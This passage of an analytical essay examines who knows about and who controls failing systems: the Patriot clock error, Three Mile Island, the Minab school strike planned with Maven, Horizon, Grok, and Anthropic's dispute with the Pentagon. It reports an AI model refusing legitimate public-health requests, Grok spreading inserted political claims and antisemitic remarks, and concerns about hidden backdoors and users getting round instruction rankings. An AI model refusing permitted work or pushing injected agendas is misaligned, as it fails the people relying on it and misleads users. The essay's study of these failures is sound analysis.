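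Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place for days, and their targets were Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles an hour.

When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the radar's next scan. It then processes only the part of the radar beam around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer accepts it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

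The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. It begins 0.000110011 and the pattern goes on forever. The computer worked with only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, worked out the consequence. As Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains, the first 23 binary digits after the point give a value that is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The rest is multiplication:

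1. For each tenth of a second, the computer lost 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, which is about 0.00000009537 seconds.
2. In 100 hours there are 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
3. After 100 hours, the computer's time was therefore 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.343 seconds behind.

GAO put the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres. That figure implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. (At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

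| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift in metres | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column scales a measured shift of 20 per cent after eight hours in proportion to time. At a shift of 50 per cent, the missile is at the edge of the gate and Patriot can no longer track it.

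Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If it times both pulses with the same slightly slow clock, the two errors almost cancel. If the true times are *T*₁ and *T*₂ and the clock's relative error is *e*, the computer gets (*T*₂ − *T*₁)(1 − *e*), which is wrong by only one part in a million.

He found that the errors no longer cancelled because a repair was incomplete. Programmers adapting the 20-year-old software to fast missiles had written a more accurate routine for converting the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer was now subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, *T*₂ − *T*₁(1 − *e*), so the result was too large by *e* × *T*₁, an error that grows for as long as the clock runs. Some of the programmers evidently knew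 that the old conversion was too crude, since they had written a better one, but their partial fix made the flaw dangerous.

### A warning without a number

The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, learned of the problem from the Israeli army, whose commanders used portable data recorders and shared the results. American commanders also had recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

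- *11 February.* The project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.
- *16 February.* Having confirmed the problem, it released corrected software.
- *21 February.* It sent Patriot users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way.
- *25 February.* The battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived.
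- *26 February.* The corrected software reached Dhahran.

The software took ten days to arrive because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in the middle of a war. But the computer could also be switched off and on again, which set its clock back to zero, took 60 to 90 seconds and needed no transport. A restart at any time in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the error within the limit. It would have left the battery out of action for a minute or so, but Dhahran had six batteries, so they could probably have been restarted one at a time.

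The message did not give a number of hours. The project office could have calculated one from the Israeli data by simple proportion, since a gate that shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours shifts by 50 per cent in 20. GAO found that Army officials never used the data this way. They believed the Israeli experience was unusual and presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance.

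The project office therefore knew how fast the error grew but not how long the batteries were running. The crew could tell how long its own computer had been on, but could not have known that the limit was 20 hours. Each needed the other's number to tell whether a battery had run too long. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been enough, and the staff in Huntsville knew enough to write one on 11 February.

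The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but firing might not have saved the soldiers, because the shot might well have failed to destroy the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that the project manager's own documents did not support his claim that Patriot had succeeded against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds, and Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit them.

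### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The Patriot crews at least received a warning, but the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania received none, even though engineers had recognised the danger more than a year earlier.

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the station's second reactor. A relief valve opened, as it should, at the top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water at the right pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

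A light in the control room was supposed to help operators keep track of the valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut, and did not heed other signs that it was open.

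Their next mistake was more serious. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. But the water level in the pressurizer was high, and the operators' training had conditioned them to keep it within set limits. They worried that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. With a valve open at the top of the pressurizer, the level there did not reliably show how much water the reactor had. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that if the operators had not reduced the flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

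At Three Mile Island, the instrument that the operators trusted most misled them, and they overrode a safety system that was working correctly. The crew of the *Vincennes* also acted on a false belief, but a correct reading was on the console in front of them.

### Engineers who had seen it coming

Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse power station, whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power. After about 20 minutes, someone closed the block valve, a backup that can stop the leak if the relief valve sticks open.

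Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, both investigated. According to the President's Commission, at least three people in different organisations then identified the problem more than a year before the accident:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power, the same event would quite possibly, "perhaps probable", have uncovered the core and might have damaged the fuel.
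- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make a mistake in such an event.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, analysed how the level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety all received his analysis.

Neither the supplier nor the regulator passed any of this on to the companies that ran the reactors. The plant's own emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve also did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

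After an incident in April 1978, an operator at Three Mile Island complained to his superiors about problems with the control room, but the company did not correct them. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms could be dangerous but never solved the problem. In the early stages of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some of the most relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

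The operators at Three Mile Island were probably not just careless, because supervisors and engineers who joined them during the accident also had trouble working out what was happening. Arguably, the operators should still bear more of the responsibility. The commission criticised some of their decisions, and staff at Davis-Besse, who had received no warning either, closed the block valve in 20 minutes. But a short notice describing the Davis-Besse event would have given the Three Mile Island operators a reason to doubt the light, and they already had the controls they needed.

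The NRC also made little use of the statistical evidence it had. It concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, although a major study of reactor safety in 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. American nuclear power plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation, and the commission that investigated the accident judged from the study's figures that people should have expected an accident like this one within that time.

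### The strike on the school in Minab

The third case is far more recent, and the evidence is much weaker. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September that draws on anonymous officials involved in the inquiry. They described a series of small mistakes, but they may have left things out, and some may have had reasons to protect their colleagues.

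Death tolls also differ. The Bloomberg investigation reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175.

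The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Military Times noted that the school also had its own website.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The people who select targets work from that database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the old classification when it prepared its target list.

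### What staff expected of Maven

Centcom plans its strikes with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, and staff use it to choose targets, match them with weapons and coordinate attacks. Officials told Bloomberg that with Maven, much of the work of preparing target lists takes several minutes instead of hours. The Minab site was one of many entered into Maven, and the output included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

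Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude. Semafor, a news website, reported that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reported that it also ranks targets and drafts legal justifications. No published report shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

According to the officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The officials could not say where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who knew the company's contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently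 from what the contract provides.

Palantir's reply is probably correct about its contract, but it does not help much in determining who could have caught the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. Centcom's staff had therefore expected a check that Palantir was able to build but that Maven apparently did not yet perform.

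Even the new functions might not have caught the mistake about the school. Software can compare only the records it has access to, and the analyst's note was in a separate system. To catch it, Maven would have needed either a connection to that system or a recent satellite image to compare with the old one.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly passed over

In July 2026 CNN published a different account, in which the commanders did receive a warning. Aydogan (2026) summarises this account in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writing that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts that certain records were years old and needed rechecking. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could join the strike list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian report on CNN's findings. Three sources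 told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency".

The commanders were in a hurry because the administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not update every record in time. They began with mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites. They left fixed sites until last, and much of the information on them was more than ten years old.

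CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true. Junior staff may have trusted the software to find stale records while senior officers approved records they knew were stale. It is still unclear whether the people who used Maven saw the alerts. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders did not know that the site contained a school, but they knew that nobody had checked it recently. They had enough information to ask for a new satellite image or to leave the site off the first day's list.

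Centcom's team for assessing the risk to civilians before an attack did not review the Minab site either, partly because of staff cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. The Defense Department had built up such teams and then cut most of their staff, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. The reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials were unsure whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

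### Were human analysts alone to blame?

Some sources blame only people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign attributed the mistaken strike on the school to the analysts who compile target lists. On this account, the analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. An internet search could have prevented the strike. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

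He is right that people made the false classification, years before anyone entered it in Maven. But his article appeared before CNN and Bloomberg reported on the ignored alerts and on how much the staff relied on the software. It also treats the fault as lying with either humans or AI, even though how carefully people check a target depends partly on what they think the software has already checked.

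The article also describes a safeguard that could have worked. One or two days before a strike, reviewers look over each target, and if something seems odd they can ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. That comparison would very likely have revealed the wall and the playground, but reviewers who saw only the old record had little reason to ask for it. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, notes that confidence in the military classification stayed high through every stage of review. Several people checked the target, but they all relied on the same false entry, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the classification was correct.

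Human Rights Watch points out that the law of war requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do this. A contract with Palantir could not have transferred that duty, whatever Centcom's staff believed about the software.

The investigators' findings about the strike also spread slowly. Centcom received the findings of an independent investigation in April, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that only a few officers could see what those involved had said in interviews. This information might have been useful to commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October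 that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while Congress was considering measures to force its release. By comparison, the Kemeny commission delivered its public report seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Where the knowledge stopped

| | Dhahran, 1991 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
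| Who knew | The project office, from Israeli data | Engineers at the supplier and another power company, and an official at the regulator | An analyst in 2019; reportedly, commanders who knew that the record was old |
| Who could act | The battery's crew, by restarting the computer | The operators, by closing the block valve or leaving the pumps alone | Centcom's staff and commanders, by rechecking the site or removing it from the list |
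| Which channel failed | A message to users that gave no number of hours | The supplier and the regulator sent no notice to power companies | A note in an unconnected system, and alerts that commanders reportedly overrode |

In each case the people in a position to act could easily have prevented the mistake by restarting a computer, closing a valve or taking one site off a list. More authority or better controls would not have helped them. This counts against the view that operators hold control because they can intervene, since these people did not know they should. It gives only limited support to the view that builders hold control. The project office and Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger better than anyone at the controls, but they could not restart the battery or close the valve from their offices and could influence the outcome only by telling someone.

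False assumptions about other people's work caused part of the damage. The project office assumed that crews would not run their computers for very long, and Centcom's staff assumed that Maven checked the age of its data. A phone call could have corrected either assumption, but people rarely make such calls because they don't feel they need to check assumptions of this kind.

Large organisations receive many reports, and the one that mattered is obvious only after an accident, so it is easy to blame them unfairly for missing it. This defence is strongest for the analyst's note in Minab, a single remark about one site among thousands. It is weaker for Three Mile Island, where three people had independently raised much the same problem after a real event. It hardly applies to Dhahran, where the project office had already confirmed the fault and was writing to users about it.

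Sending more warnings would not be enough. The operators at Three Mile Island had over 100 alarms, and the commanders in 2026 reportedly had alerts on many of their targets. An alert that appears on a large share of the records does little to help a commander find the one that is dangerously wrong. A useful warning specifies when the danger begins and what to do about it. Airbus provided both in its procedure after Qantas flight 72, which explained how pilots could recognise the failure and which unit to switch off.

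Some warnings should also be harder to override. As CNN's sources describe them, the alerts on old records worked like the soft stop on an infusion pump, which a nurse can dismiss by confirming it. Centcom could have used a hard stop instead, blocking any fixed site with an old record until someone had checked the record against a recent image. That would probably have kept the school off the list. It would also have left fewer targets for the first day of the war, which only senior commanders and their political superiors could have accepted.

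## Who can change the system once it is in use?

Some builders never change a system after they deliver it, while others go on changing it for years through updates and remote access. Operators who don't know that a builder can still change the system may be held responsible for something they did not do.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office began to install Horizon, a computer system that recorded sales and kept the accounts in its branches. ICL, a British company owned by Fujitsu of Japan, developed it, and Fujitsu staff maintained it. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most branches. If a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office generally held the manager liable for the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.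 Some of those convicted went to prison.

The Post Office assumed that only a branch's own staff could change its accounts, and therefore that any shortfall was due to their mistake or theft. About 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, challenged this in the High Court. In his *Horizon Issues* judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in the Horizon software could create false shortfalls, and that the version in use until 2010 was far from robust.

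He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the manager's knowledge. In the original version, branch computers stored each transaction and exchanged copies with Fujitsu's central servers. A support engineer could add a transaction remotely, and in some cases it would look as if someone at the branch had entered it. For years, the logs recorded when staff with special access logged on and off, but not what they did in between. The Post Office had long denied in public that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, and conceded the point only during the litigation.

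Fujitsu needed this access to repair records that sometimes became corrupted. The harm came from keeping the access secret. In a 2007 support record, an engineer who had corrected one branch's data wrote that the branch did not know about the correction and that it was best not to tell them.

Ordinary software faults are a likelier cause of most of the false shortfalls than engineers' changes, and Fraser's findings do not show otherwise. But when two parties can alter an account, a wrong balance is not enough to show which of them is at fault. The Post Office's prosecutions had depended on subpostmasters being the only ones who could. Subpostmasters were responsible for the accounts but only partly controlled them, and they could not inspect the software, see Fujitsu's changes or obtain the full records.

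Managers at the Post Office had the authority to stop the prosecutions. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his report (2025) that some Post Office staff, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless kept insisting that the data were accurate. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

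### Who sets what in an AI model

Fujitsu's engineers changed one branch's records at a time. The developer of an AI model can change how it behaves for every user at once, and has several ways of doing so. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer its customers' questions. At least five things influence each answer:

1. *Training.* The developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called its weights, until it tends to give the kind of answer the developer wants and to decline certain requests. The weights then stay the same until someone trains the model further.
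2. *The developer's published rules.* Some developers publish a description of how their models should behave. The document has no effect on the model until the developer trains the model to follow it or enforces it in some other way.
3. *The system prompt.* These are standing instructions in ordinary language, which the model receives before each conversation. The developer writes them for its own chatbot, and the bank writes them for the bank's. Either can rewrite them in minutes.
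4. *The customer's settings.* The bank decides which files the model can read, whether it can only answer questions or also move money, and when it must pass a case to a member of staff.
5. *The user's request.* The person typing decides what to ask and what information to include.

Instructions from a business customer and a user can conflict. A bank may tell the model to discuss only banking, and a user may ask it for medical advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, ranks OpenAI's own rules above the business customer's instructions, and the customer's above the user's. The model follows this ranking only as well as it has been trained to, and users sometimes find wording that gets round it.

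The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two further restrictions on Anthropic's Claude that come from outside the model. Besides its training, the commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy in which customers promise not to use Claude for certain purposes, though this promise does not change what the model can do.

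How much the developer can change later depends mainly on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change the prompt or the safeguards overnight, or replace the model. If the customer has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer change anything, and the customer can train the model further and remove some of its restrictions. When a government runs a supplier's model on a separate, secure network, the supplier's control is somewhere between these two cases.

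### The change to Grok's prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, such as baseball.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. xAI already required a review before anyone changed the prompt, but whoever did this had got round it. The company did not name the person. Its remedies suggest that a single employee could rewrite the instructions for a chatbot with millions of users without anyone else's approval.

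xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could see each change and comment on it. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without a review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that its automated systems missed.

These are sensible answers to the kind of secrecy that harmed the subpostmasters. But outsiders can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. Users noticed the change in May because it made Grok's answers absurd. A subtler instruction, for example to describe one company's products a little more warmly, might have gone unnoticed for months.

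A review also does little good if the reviewers approve a bad change. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. According to xAI, an update to the code around the model had made Grok echo extreme posts by users. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed a review this time. The underlying model had not changed in this incident or the earlier one, so anyone who had tested only the model would have had no warning.

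### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Nobody disputed that xAI could change Grok. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) fought in court over how much control a builder keeps when it cannot change a system already in use.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed many uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

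In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

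An incident that winter made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, based on press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. The California court found that Michael had not pointed to any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to it.

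On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven targeting software. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations, under two laws.

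### The Pentagon's best case

The Pentagon first argued that military decisions belong to an elected government and the commanders it appoints, that Congress and the courts decide what they may lawfully do, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use is making some of those decisions itself. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never have a veto over it. When asked who would be liable if AI made a mistake in a strike, a defence official told CBS News (*What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*) that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. If the Pentagon is responsible for the result, it has a fair claim to decide how the system is used.

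Its second argument concerned emergencies. Michael warned at an event in February that the armed forces might get used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" when they urgently needed it. Pentagon officials gave the example of responding to an intercontinental missile. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions but would have required the Pentagon to call and ask for each one in real time. If Anthropic did propose this, it was a poor idea, because officers with only a few minutes to respond to a missile have no time to negotiate with a supplier.

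A third argument was that nobody outside Anthropic can see what the company has trained into Claude. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, made the point about authority more narrowly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that military users face uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An analysis on Lawfare, a legal website, found serious legal problems in Hegseth's actions but accepted that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability.

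### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic based its main argument on its knowledge of the product. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits reflected how "these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and did not question the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic told its customer about a weakness before it caused harm and asked for a contract that reflected it, whereas the builders of the Therac-25 and of the reactor at Three Mile Island said too little about what could go wrong with their products.

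The surveillance restriction was harder to defend on technical grounds. Amodei's technical reason was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may be true, but many people would say that Congress should correct the law, and a company's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority on the subject. Anthropic replied that it did not have to sell its product for every purpose, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

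On control, Anthropic's case was strong. It told the court in Washington that it had no way to block the military's use of Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. In California, the government did not rebut its evidence on the following points:

- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts.
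- A deployed model does not change on its own. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it.
- The Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud services test each new model, with prompts that imitate real tasks, before approving it. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.
- Claude Gov has a safeguard that records how risky a prompt seems, but the safeguard cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

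This evidence also shows a weakness in Anthropic's position. If Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, it could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. The two restrictions would have protected people only to the extent that military staff chose to respect them or someone revealed a breach.

The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In February Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product he soon called a risk. On 4 March, the day after the designations were signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

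### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws: section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both allow the government to exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
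|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
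| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so, and the government stopped defending the claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to deploy a new model and tests it first, and that many suppliers of military software could try the same thing.

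Lin concluded that section 3252 covers covert acts by hostile parties, not open insistence on a contract term. The California court also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government had already conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

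A month later, the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it not to perform certain tasks. This was enough even if the company could not reach the model after delivery, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

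Anthropic had argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only hostile acts because it ends a list of them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed in her dissent that FASCSA requires malice. The majority's reading is possible but broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

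The two courts also drew different conclusions from much the same events. The Washington judges thought the refusals at the CDC and Anthropic's doubts about a military operation supported the Pentagon's fear. Lin found that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and had not acted on its doubts. The Washington judges also attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements.

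The courts differed largely because they asked different questions. The Steptoe lawyers explain that the D.C. Circuit required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. In April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, it had weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The majority therefore decided that Hegseth could reasonably fear what Anthropic's training might do. It did not need to decide how much control Anthropic actually had over Claude's military use.

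The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, Michael said in a MeriTalk report.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November and denied that the case raised any legal question of wide importance. Courts rarely grant such requests, but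 Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that this one would probably succeed, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Is training a form of control over use?

The four arrangements below give a builder very different powers after delivery.

| System | Can the builder change it in use? | Can the builder see how people use it? | Who can check a change? |
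|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Yes, including single transactions in one branch | Yes | Almost nobody outside Fujitsu, and the logs were incomplete |
| Grok on X | Yes, for all users within minutes | Yes | xAI's reviewers, and the public if the published prompt is accurate |
| Claude Gov | No, it can only offer a new model | No | The Pentagon, which tests each new model before deploying it |
| A model whose weights the customer has downloaded | No | No | The customer, who can also retrain it |

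The majority in Washington was right that a builder with no access can still have influence. If Anthropic trains a model to decline a kind of request, every copy will tend to decline it, including one on a classified network that Anthropic cannot reach. The Therac-20's mechanical interlocks likewise needed no further action from the manufacturer, and the engineers who installed them had determined part of what the machine did.

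A trained refusal, however, is much less precise than an interlock. Developers encourage a tendency with examples and feedback, and models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not want. As far as the record shows, the refusals at the CDC were an unwanted side effect of using the commercial version for specialist work. They support the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail at a bad moment, but they are poor evidence that Anthropic can decide *when* it fails. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the worry was that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason not to rely on a model in battle, but it also means that the model's builder has less control over it.

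Testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one military request in 10,000. It would answer 1,000 test prompts without a refusal about 90% of the time, since 0.9999^1000 is about 0.90. Tests would be much better at finding a model that consistently refused a type of request, such as helping to plan a strike. The Pentagon could then reject that model or keep another one ready. The remaining risk is a refusal that appears only in rare situations, such as a missile attack.

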